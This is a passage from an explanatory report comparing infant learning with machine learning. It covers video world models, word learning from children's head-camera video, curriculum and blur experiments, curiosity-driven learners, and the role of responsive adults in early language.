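ZWM's advantage could come from a better representation, from the readout method that uses dots and nudges, or from both. To find out, Aw and colleagues trained the smaller network in three ways on the same video. They read out each version by "matching", the method they used for DINOv3, and by "perturbing", their own method.

| What the network sees in training | Readout | Motion | Depth | Outlines |
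|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of frame 1, 10% of frame 2 | Matching | 53% | 87% | 0.42 |
| | Perturbing | 62% | 94% | 0.50 |
| 10% of each frame | Matching | 34% | 70% | 0.38 |
| | Perturbing | 54% | 72% | 0.48 |
| 55% of each frame | Matching | 13% | 54% | 0.16 |
| | Perturbing | 48% | 74% | 0.21 |

Perturbing beat matching in every case, and lopsided training beat even training with either readout, so both the readout and the training matter. In the main text, Aw and colleagues explain the effect by saying that evenly trained networks have a similar representation but respond badly to perturbation. Their own figures don't fit that explanation very well. The network that saw 55% of each frame received the same total amount of information as the standard one, yet it scored 13% on motion with matching instead of 53%, so its representation was much worse. The network that saw 10% of each frame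 responded to perturbation almost as well as the standard one when outlining objects.

The table also shows that judging a network by a single readout can be misleading. Matching alone would suggest that the 55% version had learned almost nothing about motion, but perturbing the same network gives 48%. After training on BabyView, V-JEPA2 followed points correctly only 22% of the time by matching, but it had learned a great deal about objects that matching did not reveal. With a classifier trained on labelled photographs, the same frozen network named the right one of ImageNet's thousand categories 53% of the time.

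Perturbing needs no labels, but a person had to write each procedure, deciding that the ball should move by 25 to 35 pixels, that the corners should stay fixed, and that object outlines were worth asking about. In the terms used earlier, this is closer to a strong inductive bias, and is neither supervision nor learning. Aw and colleagues suggest that evolution might have built such procedures into the brain as fixed circuits, since they are short enough for a genome to carry, while experience supplies the predictor. They allow that infants might learn the procedures instead. Both are guesses, but the experiment shows that the innate part could be about the size of a few short programs, which challenges the view that infants must be born with detailed knowledge about objects.

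ZWM also has limits that matter for a comparison with infants. It has no named categories, so it can outline a dog but not connect it to the word "dog" or to other dogs. Because it works from only two frames, it cannot represent an object that has gone behind a sofa, an ability psychologists call object permanence and have tested in infants for decades. When the future is uncertain, as with a ball that might roll left or right, it predicts a blurry average. Aw and colleagues have not yet compared it with children on the same tests.

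### Why words are still hard

The gap over named categories matters because *EgoBabyVLM* (Lin, Rust and colleagues, 2026) found that machines learn words poorly from the same video. The study trained two common kinds of vision-and-language system on BabyView, using automatic transcripts of the speech. One was contrastive, like the network that learned from Sam, and the other learned to write captions. The study tested each system on nouns, adjectives and eight kinds of grammatical construction, using words from that system's training data. Random guessing would score 50%.

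The two systems scored 53.6% and 50.5%. The same designs scored 66.5% and 61.9% when trained on about the same number of picture–text pairs from a collection of captioned photographs, and 56.1% and 51.5% when trained on instructional videos from the web. Large systems trained on web data scored between 79% and 93%.

Lin and colleagues attribute the difference to how rarely the speech in children's video concerns what is in view. They used CLIP to score each utterance's similarity to its own frame and to a random frame, then measured how well the two sets of scores separated. If people always talked about what was in front of the camera, the scores would hardly overlap, and the measure would be near 1. It was 0.92 for captioned photographs, 0.19 for instructional videos and 0.01 for BabyView. *Assessing the alignment between infants' visual and linguistic experience* (2025) similarly found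 that a child seldom sees an object at the moment someone names it.

The researchers then gave a growing share of the photographs the wrong captions. The contrastive system's score fell from 66.5% to 64.6% when half the captions were wrong, to 61.2% when three quarters were, and to chance when all were. The fall supports their explanation, but surprisingly, a system trained with three quarters of its captions wrong still does much better than one trained on BabyView. Either far fewer than a quarter of BabyView's utterances describe the picture, which the scores make plausible, or something else about the data also lowers the score, such as blurry video or short utterances. BabyView's utterances average five words, while the captions average ten.

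This does not necessarily contradict the results from Sam's video, where the network scored 61.6% with chance at 25%, because the tests were very different. Vong and colleagues tested common nouns with frames from the same home. Lin and colleagues used realistic and cartoon pictures, included rare words, and also tested grammar. When Vong and colleagues tested their network on unfamiliar pictures and a wider range of words, its score also dropped, to 34.7%. Both results are consistent with a learner that picks up the names of things it sees often, in the places where it sees them, and transfers little of that to other settings.

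Better use of the pictures has helped a little. Silva, Gebreselasie and colleagues (2026), in *Objects Before Words*, noticed that the thing somebody names is often missing from the frame that goes with the utterance but appears a moment earlier or later. Their system follows each object through several nearby frames and links the utterance to the object that fits best. On 15 of Sam's words, this raised the score from 70.2% to 72.8%. They report one training run of each system, so part of that difference could be luck. The system also had another piece of outside help, because the outlines of the objects came from a program that people had already trained to draw them. ZWM can draw such outlines after learning only from children's video, so combining the two would be an obvious next step.

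Lin and colleagues have turned their tests into a public challenge, in which systems may learn only from BabyView. They suggest adding several abilities that current systems lack, including connecting speech with events somewhat before or after it, using gaze and pointing to work out what a speaker means, and linking words to actions as well as to still pictures.

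## Input that changes with age and input the learner chooses

Sam's camera recorded equally sharp video throughout filming, and the experimenters then decided which parts each network received and when. A baby's eyesight, by contrast, improves over the first months, and sitting, crawling and walking give the baby new views. The baby also looks at some things and ignores others. These changes and choices could help a baby learn without anyone giving it answers. Researchers can test this by changing the order of a machine's training material or by letting the machine pick its own. An engineer who chooses the order is helping the machine, whereas much of the order in a baby's input comes from its own physical development.

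### What a baby can see

A newborn must be closer than 20 feet to make out something that an adult can see clearly from 600 feet. Raj and Gandhi (2025), in *Mimicking Human Visual Development for Learning Robust Image Representations*, add that eyesight takes a few years to reach adult levels. Newborns also have trouble seeing faint differences in brightness and have weak colour vision.

Posture and movement also affect what a baby sees. A crawling baby sees a lot of floor. A sitting baby can see as far as a walking one, but doesn't get the streaming motion of the scene that walking produces. Zaadnoordijk and colleagues report that walking babies fetch distant objects and often carry them to their mothers, while crawlers tend to stay put and explore what is near.

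Head-camera recordings show that infants under three months have a face in view for more than 15 minutes of every hour of visual experience, usually less than two feet away and with both eyes visible. Near the first birthday, this falls to about 6 minutes. Hands increasingly replace faces, and in more than 85% of the images that contain hands, the hands are holding or moving an object. Smith and Slone (2017), in *A Developmental Approach to Machine Learning?*, point out that other people are in view equally often at both ages because babies can't be left alone. The older baby sees different parts of them. According to Lin and colleagues, the finding is based on 143 hours of video.

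The views are also very repetitive. In the first year, three people account for about 80% of the faces a baby sees. At mealtimes, babies of eight to ten months see a few kinds of object very often and most kinds rarely, and they tend to learn the names of the common ones soon after their first birthday.

Smith and Slone suspect that this order, with faces early and objects later, helps explain what children can do at two. A two-year-old who sees one green tractor and hears its name will then recognise red tractors, antique tractors and ride-on mowers as tractors. Smith and Slone hypothesise that close-up faces tune the early stages of the visual system, and that every later kind of recognition depends on those stages. Head cameras record what babies see, but nobody can rear a child on the same views in a different order to test whether the order matters.

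### Starting small

Linguists and psychologists had already argued over a similar idea about language. Adults remember more than toddlers and progress faster when they begin a new language, but people who begin as children end up with better grammar. Elissa Newport and Jacqueline Johnson tested 46 Chinese and Korean speakers who had moved to the United States. Those who had arrived before the age of seven judged the grammar of English sentences as well as native speakers did. Among those who arrived later, scores fell with age at arrival until about puberty.

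In 1990 Newport proposed that children learn language better than adults because they take in less, a hypothesis she called "less is more". The Turkish word *evlerde*, for example, means "in the houses" and has three parts, *ev* (house), *ler* (plural) and *de* (in). An adult who stores the whole word with its whole meaning has to work out which part means what. There are seven ways to choose one or more parts of the sound and seven ways to do the same for the meaning, so there are 49 possible pairings. A child who catches only *ev* and notices only the house has one pairing to consider. That pairing will sometimes be wrong, but the right pairings should recur most often.

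In 1993, Jeffrey Elman tried the idea by training a small neural network to predict the next word in sentences from an artificial grammar, such as "boys who chase dogs see girls", where "see" has to agree with the distant "boys". The network failed to learn the grammar when it received the full mixture of simple and complex sentences from the beginning. It succeeded when Elman began with simple sentences and gradually added complex ones. It also succeeded on the full mixture when he wiped its memory after every three or four words and then lengthened the interval in stages. The growing-memory version is closer to Newport's proposal, because the input stays the same and only the learner changes.

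Douglas Rohde and David Plaut could not reproduce the advantage of starting small. In experiments published in 1999, networks that received the full language from the start did as well as networks that started small, and often better. The advantage of the full language grew when Rohde and Plaut made the artificial language more like English by restricting which nouns could go with which verbs. They suspected that Elman's network had failed on the full mixture because its starting weights were too close to zero for it to learn much.

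Rohde and Plaut also pointed out that a network of this kind starts small anyway. Patterns between neighbouring words are the easiest way to lower the loss, so it learns those first, and it can use distant words only once its memory is good enough to hold them. Staging the input therefore only removes useful examples. They thought that adults' difficulty with a second language was more likely to come from the habits of their first language than from a large memory.

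Their result has held up fairly well with modern language models. In the BabyLM Challenge, which began in 2023, teams train models on at most 100 million words, roughly what the organisers estimate a child hears by the early teens, or on 10 million in a smaller category. Many teams in the first round tried curricula, which the organisers judged "largely unsuccessful", with modest gains in some cases. A Cambridge team led by Richard Diehl Martinez tried limiting the vocabulary early in training, ordering the texts by difficulty, and starting with the easier task of predicting the class of a missing word. None of these consistently beat the team's own model without a curriculum, and careful choice of the model's design and settings helped much more. The leading entries of 2024 and 2025 also succeeded mainly because of new designs and training objectives.

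In 2024 Steven Feng, Noah Goodman and Michael Frank trained models on 29 million words of speech to children. Presenting the speech in order of the children's age made no real difference, but the order of sentences within a conversation did matter. That makes sense for a model that learns by predicting, because the previous sentence often helps it predict the next one, while the fact that a child was two in one recording and four in another does not.

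### Blurred pictures first

Vision experiments have given more support to the idea of starting small, although the best-known one lacked an important control. That experiment began with a puzzle about babies born with cataracts so dense that they see no patterns. If surgeons remove the cataracts when the baby is between two and six months old, eyesight catches up well on most measures. But de Heering (2016) reports that even a few months of blindness leave patients less sensitive in adulthood to the spacing of features in a face, which most people use to tell one person from another. The usual explanation is a critical period, a stretch of early life in which the brain needs to see faces.

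Vogelsang, Gilad-Gutnick and colleagues (2018), in *Potential downside of high initial visual acuity*, proposed instead that the patients start with eyesight that is too sharp. While a baby is blind, its eyes keep maturing, so after surgery it sees more sharply than a newborn. A blurred face has no fine detail, so a visual system that starts with blur must combine information over large areas of the image. On this account, a patient who skips the blur never learns to combine information this way.

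To test whether starting with blurry images helps, Pawan Sinha's team trained a network to recognise people from photographs of faces. One version received blurred photographs for the first half of its training and sharp ones for the second. Other versions received the same photographs in the opposite order, or only sharp ones. The network that began with blur developed units that responded to larger areas of the image, and it kept them after the switch to sharp photographs. It also recognised faces best on average across test photographs with different amounts of blur. In the National Eye Institute's *NIH-funded study proposes blurry vision in babies may guide brain development* (2018), Sinha suggested that engineers might do well to train on degraded images first, but warned against treating such networks as stand-ins for the human visual system.

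Katzhendler and Weinshall (2019), in *Blurred Images Lead to Bad Local Minima*, repeated the experiment and found that the network trained only on sharp photographs was better at recognising sharp photographs. The network that started with blurred photographs did better only when the average included blurred test photographs, which the sharp-only network had not been trained on. They then trained another network on a mix of sharp and blurred photographs throughout, and it did better than the blur-first network over the whole range of tests.

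They then trained two networks identically on the mixture, except that one first made 250 passes through the data with only blurred photographs. That network did worse despite the extra training. Finally, they tested how well the larger units transferred to new faces, indoor scenes and flowers, and the units that had developed on sharp photographs did better on all three. In these experiments, blurred photographs were useful, but there was no benefit to presenting them first.

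Sinha's group has since tested the prediction on patients in India who had been blind from infancy and had surgery between the ages of 5 and 23. Before surgery, some could see about as well as a newborn and others could see less. Afterwards, both groups had similar eyesight. Over the following years, those who had seen less than a newborn got better at recognising flowers and bicycles but not faces, while those with newborn-like sight improved on all three, as the hypothesis predicts. However, the groups were small, and the statistical test did not find the predicted difference between them. Patients with newborn-like sight had also seen more as babies, so a critical period would explain the pattern equally well. So would Smith and Slone's suggestion that the patients had missed months of seeing faces close up.

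### Does order add anything to variety?

Engineers still use blur in training because it makes networks more robust to damaged images. Raj and Gandhi trained a network on small photographs of ten kinds of object. They started with heavy blur, reduced it over the first fifth of training, and then tested the network on images with noise, snow, frost and other damage that was not in the training images.

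| Training schedule | Errors on clean images | Errors on damaged images |
|---|---|---|
| Sharp images only | 5.4% | 24.6% |
| Blurred first, then mostly sharp | 6.6% | 17.6% |
| One image in five blurred throughout | 6.2% | 18.0% |
| Blurred first, then only sharp | 20.2% | 23.5% |
| Sharp first, then mostly blurred | 15.0% | 36.0% |

Starting with blur reduced errors on damaged images by seven percentage points, but mixing blurred images in throughout training achieved nearly all of that reduction, with slightly fewer errors on clean images. The two schedules are also more alike than their names suggest, because Raj and Gandhi kept mixing in blurred images until the end to stop the network from forgetting what it had learned from blur. By their formula, these made up a fifth of the images in the last 160 of 200 passes. Without them, most of the benefit of starting with blur vanished. The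 last row is not strong evidence that order matters. That network spent most of its training on heavily blurred images as well as receiving them last, so its poor results on sharp images are unsurprising.

Two other experiments compared training on images in order with training on the same images shuffled, and did find a difference. Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, reviewed decades of measurements of how eyesight, contrast sensitivity and colour vision develop from birth to 25, and altered a network's training images to match. They tested the network on pictures in which shape and texture conflict, such as an aeroplane covered in elephant skin. Adults go by shape about 96% of the time. A network with ordinary training did so 34% of the time. One trained on a version of the developmental schedule did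 so 70% of the time, and its accuracy on ordinary photographs rose from 63% to 65%. A stronger version of the schedule raised the shape figure to 83% but lost about four points of accuracy.

Blur contributed little. The network chose shape 41% of the time with only the blur schedule and 73% with only the contrast schedule, which removes the parts of an image too faint for a child of the simulated age to see and leaves mostly outlines. When Lu and colleagues kept the same alterations but shuffled the ages at random, the network relied on shape markedly less than with the ages in order.

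Those networks mostly learned from labelled photographs. *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes* (Cai, Lin and colleagues, 2025) used self-supervised learning on video instead. For the first 30% of training, the images went from grey to coloured and from blurred to sharp. Throughout training, the network also learned to give neighbouring frames similar representations. On Sam's video, one such network, with a readout trained on labels, recognised 63.0% of everyday objects. The figure was 56.3% when the same early images were shuffled and 54.9% with standard training. The ordered schedule beat the shuffled one for all four combinations of network and method tested, and it also helped with damaged images from Sam's video. On clean photographs from ImageNet, it did no better than standard training for two of the four combinations. Cai and colleagues chose the length of the early phase by searching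 for the best results, then used the same length for the shuffled version, so the comparison may slightly favour their own schedule.

The evidence on whether order helps is inconsistent. For blur alone, mixing blurred and sharp images did better than ordering them in one careful comparison and about as well in another, although Cai and colleagues report an advantage for ordering. Schedules that also change contrast or colour have done better than their shuffled versions, at least on damaged images and on shape. Nobody seems to have run all of these schedules on the same network with the same tests, so it is unclear whether the difference comes from the schedules or from how each team measured success.

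Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, suggest a reason why a poor early view might help and why it often won't. They laid a faint pattern over photographs of ten kinds of object. In one condition the pattern matched the object one time in ten, so it gave no clue to what the object was. In another it always matched, as if every dog had stripes and every cat had dots. They then tested the networks on photographs with the wrong pattern, such as a dog with dots.

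Networks that had learned with the unreliable pattern named the object 30.5% of the time and the pattern 6.8% of the time. Networks that had learned with the reliable pattern always answered according to the pattern. When Park and colleagues degraded the images but left the pattern reliable, the networks still got none of the objects right. These results suggest that degraded input helps only if the degradation removes the misleading clue. Lu and colleagues' contrast schedule may work because texture is often faint and disappears at low contrast, whereas blurring a picture of a cat on a sofa leaves the sofa as a clue.

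The benefit did not last either. Park and colleagues then trained all the networks on images with a reliable pattern. After a single pass, the networks with the best start recognised only 4.7% of the objects with a wrong pattern, and after 48 passes they recognised none. In the cataract patients, by contrast, the effects of early loss last for decades. Engineers can largely choose how adjustable an ordinary network's weights remain at the end of training, whereas parts of the brain become less adjustable with age. We therefore can't infer from this experiment whether an early advantage would also fade in a child.

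### Infant video in age order

In *Curriculum Learning with Infant Egocentric Videos* (2023), Sheybani, Smith and colleagues divided infants' head-camera recordings into age groups, the youngest two to four months old and the oldest ten to twelve months. They trained several self-supervised networks on one group after another, and the networks learned best when they began with the youngest. Training from youngest to oldest led to better toy recognition than the reverse order, and it still did when the researchers changed the frame rate, the length of each stage and the method of adjusting the weights.

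They traced the benefit to the youngest infants' video being slow and simple. A baby who can't yet sit up sees scenes that Indiana University's *ModelVsBaby* describes as dominated by faces, ceilings and other large, stable structures. Such scenes are easy for a program that predicts hidden parts of a video, and they may let it learn what stays the same from moment to moment before fast-moving hands and toys appear. This fits the earlier results on how time order helps a learner separate causes.

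Again, the benefit depends on the learner. ZWM, for example, did about as well on one child's recordings in age order as in shuffled order. The natural comparison for infant video is also hard to construct. Training on the oldest infants' video first reverses the order, but it doesn't show how a network would do with the same number of slow, simple clips spread throughout training. A control of that kind cast doubt on the benefit of blur.

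Both kinds of experiment leave out babies' influence on their own input. Video of a ten-month-old contains so many hands on objects partly because the baby reaches for things and turns to look at them.

### Neither too simple nor too complex

Even before they can reach, babies choose by looking away. In 2012, Celeste Kidd, Steven Piantadosi and Richard Aslin, who had also worked on the 1996 syllable experiment, showed seven- and eight-month-olds animations in which objects popped out of boxes. They recorded the moment at which each baby lost interest. To measure how surprising each event was, they used a simple learner that started with no expectations and counted what happened. The complexity of an event was

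complexity = −log₂ p(event | events so far),

which is the same quantity as the loss in next-item prediction.

Suppose there are three boxes, and the learner starts by counting each as if it had opened once. After ten events, nine from the left box and one from the middle, it gives the left box a probability of (9 + 1)/(10 + 3), or 0.77. Another event from the left box has a complexity of 0.4 bits, compared with 2.7 bits for one from the middle box and 3.7 bits for one from the right box, which has never opened. Babies were most likely to look away when an event was very predictable or very surprising, and least likely in between.

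Dupoux and colleagues describe this as a curriculum that babies generate for themselves and that maximizes their learning. Kidd's experiment doesn't fully support that claim, because it measured how long babies looked and didn't test whether they learned more from moderately surprising events. Babies could prefer moderate surprise for other reasons.

### Curiosity as learning progress

One theory is that a learner should prefer moderately predictable input because it seeks progress in learning. The simplest form of machine curiosity instead rewards a program for prediction error, so the program goes wherever it predicts badly. In 2018, Yuri Burda and colleagues put such a program into a maze containing a television whose channel it could change. Random pictures are never predictable, so the television kept providing reward, and the program took much longer to find its way through the maze.

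A better reward is the amount by which the error falls. Let θ be the learner's weights now, θ′ its weights after some time spent on activity a, and L its loss on that activity. Then the expected learning progress is

LP(a) = E[ L(θ) − L(θ′) ],

where E is the average over what might happen. The table gives invented numbers, in bits, for a baby who can predict a blank wall perfectly and television static not at all.

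| What the baby could watch | Loss now | Loss after another minute | Learning progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| A blank wall | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Falling blocks | 2.0 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| Adults discussing tax | 6.0 | 5.9 | 0.1 |
| Television static | 8.0 | 8.0 | 0.0 |

A learner that seeks prediction error would watch the static, while one that seeks progress in prediction would watch the blocks. Once the second learner can predict the blocks, it stops making progress and moves on, perhaps to the conversation. It would prefer things of medium complexity, because it has nothing left to learn from very easy things and cannot yet learn from very hard ones.

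A learner can't know how much progress it will make on an activity before trying it. Pierre-Yves Oudeyer, Frédéric Kaplan and Verena Hafner dealt with this in 2007 by assuming that recent progress would continue. Their learner, a robot dog on a baby's play mat, predicted the effects of its own actions and mostly chose the kind of action on which its errors had lately fallen fastest. At first it moved more or less at random. Later it bit the toy it could bite and hit the one it could hit, and later still it mainly called to another robot that answered. The researchers didn't set this order, but they had chosen the toys, the possible actions and a partner that would reply.

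Some evidence suggests that babies do something similar. In 2020, Francesco Poli and colleagues showed eight-month-olds a series of pictures whose locations they could gradually learn to predict. For each picture, the researchers calculated how much it would change the expectations of an ideal learner. Babies tended to look away when there was little left to learn. This comes closer to the theory than the experiment with the boxes did, but it still relies on a model of an ideal learner, because nobody can measure a baby's loss directly.

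Choosing what to look at also gives a learner better images to learn from. Sven Bambach and colleagues (2018) put head cameras on toddlers and their parents while they played together with 24 toys, then trained one network on the toddlers' views and another on the parents'. The network trained on the toddlers' views was better at recognising the toys in new photographs. Toddlers hold things close to their faces and turn them round, which gives large images from many angles. Both networks had labels for the toys, so the gain came from the selection of views.

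### Moving to see

In 1963, Richard Held and Alan Hein asked whether it matters that a learner produces its own input, even if the input is the same. They raised most of their ten pairs of kittens in the dark. For three hours a day, they put each pair in a drum with striped walls. One kitten wore a harness and could walk around. A system of bars carried the other in a small gondola, so it moved and turned whenever its partner did. Both kittens saw almost the same stripes moving in the same way, but only the walking kitten could connect the motion with its own steps.

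The walking kittens soon stretched out their paws when lowered towards a surface, and they avoided the apparently deep side of a glass-covered drop. The carried kittens did not reliably do either until they had spent two days running about freely in the light.

The quick recovery suggests that the carried kittens could still see depth and lacked only the link between seeing and moving. They may also have stopped paying attention, since nothing they did affected what they saw. Richard Walk and colleagues later gave kittens that could not walk around something interesting to watch, toy cars racing past, and these kittens did learn to judge depth. This suggests that a kitten needs a reason to look, and that walking is one way to provide it. Held and Hein's result is still a problem for anyone who trains a network on a child's video and expects it to learn what the child did, because the network,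 like the carried kittens, has no control over what it sees.

Acting can also show a learner which of two related things affects the other, which watching often does not. A toddler who watches her father use a wall switch can't tell whether the switch affects the lamp or the lamp affects the switch, because the two always change together. If she flips the switch herself at moments she chooses, and the lamp responds each time, she can rule out that the lamp moves the switch. Dupoux and colleagues list the difficulty of telling correlation from cause among the main limits of learning from observation.

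### A proposal with three systems

In 2026, Dupoux and colleagues proposed machines that learn by both watching and acting, and that switch between the two on their own. "System A" learns by observation, for instance by predicting hidden parts of its input. "System B" learns by action, trying things and adjusting to the results, as in reinforcement learning. Each could make up for a weakness in the other. System A has no way to choose what data to get next, and System B needs a huge number of attempts because a body can move in hundreds of ways and the world has endless states.

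System A could give System B a compact representation of the world in place of raw pixels, and predictions of what each action would cause, so that System B can plan before it moves. System A could also supply a reward for curiosity, such as learning progress. System B could collect better data for System A by turning the eyes, walking to a better viewpoint or picking something up. Programs that play board and video games already combine the two systems in this way, but engineers fix the combination in advance.

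"System M", for meta-control, would do the switching. It would choose which connections to open without processing sights or sounds itself, using a few summary signals such as how large System A's prediction errors are, how uncertain System A is, whether a face is looking at the learner, and whether the body is tired or in pain. Dupoux and colleagues write System M as a policy π(aᵐ | sᵐ), which gives the probability of each switching action aᵐ in internal state sᵐ.

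When a toddler gets a new toy, System A might predict poorly what it will do, so System M would pass control to System B, which would bang the toy about while System A learned from the results. If progress stalled and another child picked up the toy, System M might direct the eyes towards that child so that System A could learn by watching. During sleep, System M might shut off the senses and muscles and replay stored experience to both systems. Jiang and colleagues' network needed this sort of replay to learn words when it was trained on Sam's days in order.

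Dupoux and colleagues call their design "a blueprint, a conceptual sketch", and nobody has built the complete system. Parts of it exist separately, such as programs that replay their most surprising experiences more often and programs that set how long they plan before acting. Nobody knows whether the parts would work together. The system would also be difficult to start, because System A needs data that System B collects, System B needs System A's representations to act sensibly, and System M needs reliable signals from both.

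They propose copying evolution. System M's rules would stay fixed for life, as if natural selection had set them, though they admit this may seem extreme for humans, who go to school. An outer process would adjust the rules and the starting state of the other two systems, and an inner process would let each candidate learn from its own experience. This is close to Turing's plan to build one child machine after another and keep the best. It would take a lot of computation, since each candidate would have to go through a whole simulated childhood before it could be judged. People would also have to choose the worlds the candidates grow up in and decide what counts as growing up well.

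## What responsive adults contribute

A simulated childhood like the one Dupoux and colleagues propose would also need other people. When a ten-month-old picks up a cup, her father may look at it too, say "cup" in a sing-song voice, and respond to whatever sound she makes next. No one responded this way to the networks that learned from Sam's video.

### Scaffolding

Psychologists call this kind of help scaffolding. David Wood, Jerome Bruner and Gail Ross introduced the term in 1976, in a paper on how a tutor helped three- to five-year-olds build a pyramid out of wooden blocks. The tutor simplified the task and kept the children interested, but let them do whatever they could alone.

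Adults help babies learn language in at least four ways. They follow the baby's gaze so that both attend to the same thing, which psychologists call joint attention. They name what the baby is holding. They exaggerate their speech, using a higher and more varied pitch, short sentences and a lot of repetition. They also reply promptly. *Temporal Coordination in Mother–Infant Vocal Interaction* reports that mothers usually start to speak within a second of the baby falling silent. A prompt reply that depends on what the baby has just done is called a contingent response.

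Some of the help adults give is also supervision, since a word like "cup" is a label, but when the adult says it also matters. In 1986, Michael Tomasello and Jeffrey Farrar taught new words to ten children aged 17 months. The children learned a word better when the adult named something they were already attending to than when the adult tried to redirect their attention. The adult gave the correct label in both cases, so the difference came from how the adult helped. In 2012, Chen Yu and Linda Smith used head cameras to record what toddlers saw while their parents named new toys. The toddlers were more likely to learn a name if the toy was large and central in their view when they heard it, often because they were holding it. A few such moments may teach a child more than hours of speech about things that are out of sight, which is most of what the microphones pick up in children's video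 recordings.

Babies also influence adults. *Look Who's Talking NOW!* describes an experiment in which mothers watched their four-month-olds on a video screen and tried to make them happy by talking, though the babies could not hear them. An experimenter out of view entertained each baby whenever the mother used a particular style of speech, and the mothers gradually shifted towards the style that seemed to work. *Social and endogenous infant vocalizations* describes several experiments showing that, by five or six months, babies make more speech-like sounds when a parent suddenly stops responding, as if to restart the exchange. Adults are more likely to answer sounds that resemble speech.

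Babies with responsive parents tend to know more words, but babies who babble a lot also get more replies, so it is hard to tell from ordinary observation what the replies contribute. To find out, an experimenter has to change the replies while keeping the amount of speech the same.

### Mandarin from a person and from a screen

Late in their first year, babies get worse at telling foreign speech sounds apart. Patricia Kuhl, Feng-Ming Tsao and Huei-Mei Liu studied this loss in 2003 with nine-month-old American babies. In 12 laboratory sessions of about 25 minutes, roughly five hours in all, native Mandarin speakers read picture books to some of the babies and played with toys. Other babies had the same kind of sessions in English. The researchers then tested whether the babies could tell apart two Mandarin consonants that English-learning babies gradually stop distinguishing. The babies who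 had heard Mandarin did better than those who had heard only English, and about as well as babies growing up in Taiwan.

In a second experiment, a different group of babies watched video or listened to audio recordings of the same speakers presenting the same material. They did no better than the babies who had heard only English.

The English sessions show that friendly visits to a laboratory don't improve hearing in general, and the recordings show that five hours of Mandarin sounds were not enough by themselves. But the comparison doesn't isolate responsiveness. A person in the room is more interesting than a screen, and the babies paid more attention to the live speakers. The live speakers also looked at the things they were naming and could wait for the baby to look too. According to *Motherese in Interaction*, a systematic review, Kuhl wondered whether the benefit came from greater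 motivation, the richer information in a social setting, or both. She later suggested that the parts of the brain that deal with other people act as a gate for language learning.

Later experiments support parts of this. In 2015, Barbara Conboy and colleagues gave babies live sessions in Spanish. The babies who looked back and forth more between the tutor and the toys later showed a stronger brain response to Spanish sounds. In 2018, Sarah Lytle and colleagues let 31 nine-month-olds start Mandarin video clips by touching a screen. Brain responses showed signs of learning the sounds in babies who did this alongside another baby, but not in babies who did it alone. The other baby knew no Mandarin, so company must have helped in some other way, presumably by keeping the babies alert, which favours motivation over information as the explanation. These samples are small, and nobody seems to have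 repeated the comparison of live and recorded speech on the scale of the ManyBabies projects.

Babies can also learn from recordings. *Plasticity after perceptual narrowing for voice perception* cites two cases that resemble Kuhl's experiment. Babies of eight to ten months regained their sensitivity to faces of another race after watching videos every day for three weeks. Twelve-month-olds regained their sensitivity to foreign musical rhythms from a CD that played at home while their parents did other things. The eight-month-olds who distinguished *bidaku* from other strings of syllables had heard the syllables only from a loudspeaker. So perceptual learning does not always require a live partner. A partner may matter more for speech sounds, or may make up for short exposure.

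### The timing of a smile

Michael Goldstein, Andrew King and Meredith West used a design in 2003 that comes closer to isolating responsiveness. They asked the mothers of about 15 eight-month-olds to smile, move closer and touch the baby as soon as it made a sound. Another 15 mothers served as a yoked control. They did the same things equally often, but the experimenters told them when, following the timing of a mother in the first group, so their responses did not depend on what their own babies did.

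Babies whose mothers responded promptly began to make more mature sounds, with fuller voicing and quicker transitions from consonant to vowel, while the other babies did not. The mothers responded silently, so the babies can't have been copying them. The mothers also responded to both mature and immature sounds, so a baby couldn't tell from a smile which sounds were better. In this report's terms, the mothers gave assistance but not supervision. Perhaps the babies became more interested in making sounds and improved through the effort.

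*Intersubjectivity and the Emergence of Words* describes a later experiment in which mothers of nine-month-olds replied aloud, giving the babies an example to copy. Some mothers said a clear vowel, and others said a word that alternated consonants and vowels. When the replies promptly followed babbling, the babies shifted towards the kind of sound they heard, producing more vowels in one group and more consonant–vowel syllables in the other. When the replies came at times unrelated to the babbling, the babies didn't adopt the pattern.

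A weakness of the yoked control is that a mother who smiles at random moments behaves oddly, which may distract her baby. If so, the experiment partly measures the harm of mistimed replies. The effects are also short-term changes in babbling, and we can't tell from a half-hour session whether a child will talk sooner.

Researchers have tested the longer-term effects of responsiveness by coaching parents. *Infant Vocal Behavior During Contingent Vocal Imitation and Its Interruption* cites a trial in which coaching from six months of age led to more back-and-forth exchanges and to larger vocabularies at 18 months. In another trial, Michelle McGillion and colleagues randomly assigned 142 families with 11-month-olds to advice about talking or advice about dental health. The first group learned to notice what interested the baby and talk about it for 15 minutes a day over a month. Among poorer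 families, parents in this group reported that their children said more words at 15 and 18 months than parents in the dental group did, but the difference had gone by 24 months. The parents counted the words themselves and knew which advice they had received, which may have inflated the early gains. Responsiveness probably speeds up early vocabulary growth, but a month of it doesn't seem to leave a lasting advantage.

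### Video chat

Sarah Roseberry, Kathy Hirsh-Pasek and Roberta Golinkoff (2014) used Skype to separate responsiveness from physical presence. They taught new verbs to 36 toddlers aged two to two and a half. A third were taught by an experimenter in the room, a third were taught by the same experimenter over live video, and the rest watched a recording of her video chat with a different child. In the recording she asked questions, paused and smiled, but her timing suited the other child.

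Toddlers learned the verbs in person and over live video, but not from the recording. Both video groups watched a person teach the same words on a flat screen, so neither the screen nor the amount of speech can explain the difference between them. Attention might explain it, since toddlers may look harder at someone who responds to them, and those who looked more at the experimenter's eyes learned more. If so, responsiveness helps by attracting attention, which would make it useful to a toddler but perhaps not to a machine.

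In 2017 Lauren Myers and colleagues studied 60 children aged one to two. For a week, some had video chats with a new adult and others watched recordings of her. Both groups paid attention, but the children who chatted with her learned more. Only the oldest of them learned more words. But in 2018 Georgene Troseth and colleagues tested 176 toddlers and concluded that responsiveness on a screen was not enough for the toddlers to learn a word from video.

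The result can also depend on the test. Bannard and Tomasello (2012), in *Can We Dissociate Contingency Learning from Social Learning in Word Acquisition*, taught words to two-year-olds in either an interactive or a non-social setting. Only the children from the interactive setting succeeded when asked to point to the right object, but both groups succeeded when the test measured where they looked. Bannard and Tomasello suggest that the two tests reflect two kinds of learning. A child might associate a sound with an object through exposure alone, yet need interaction to learn that the sound is a word people use to refer to the object. This fits Endress's argument that tracking which syllables go together is different from knowing a word.

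### Where adults seldom talk to babies

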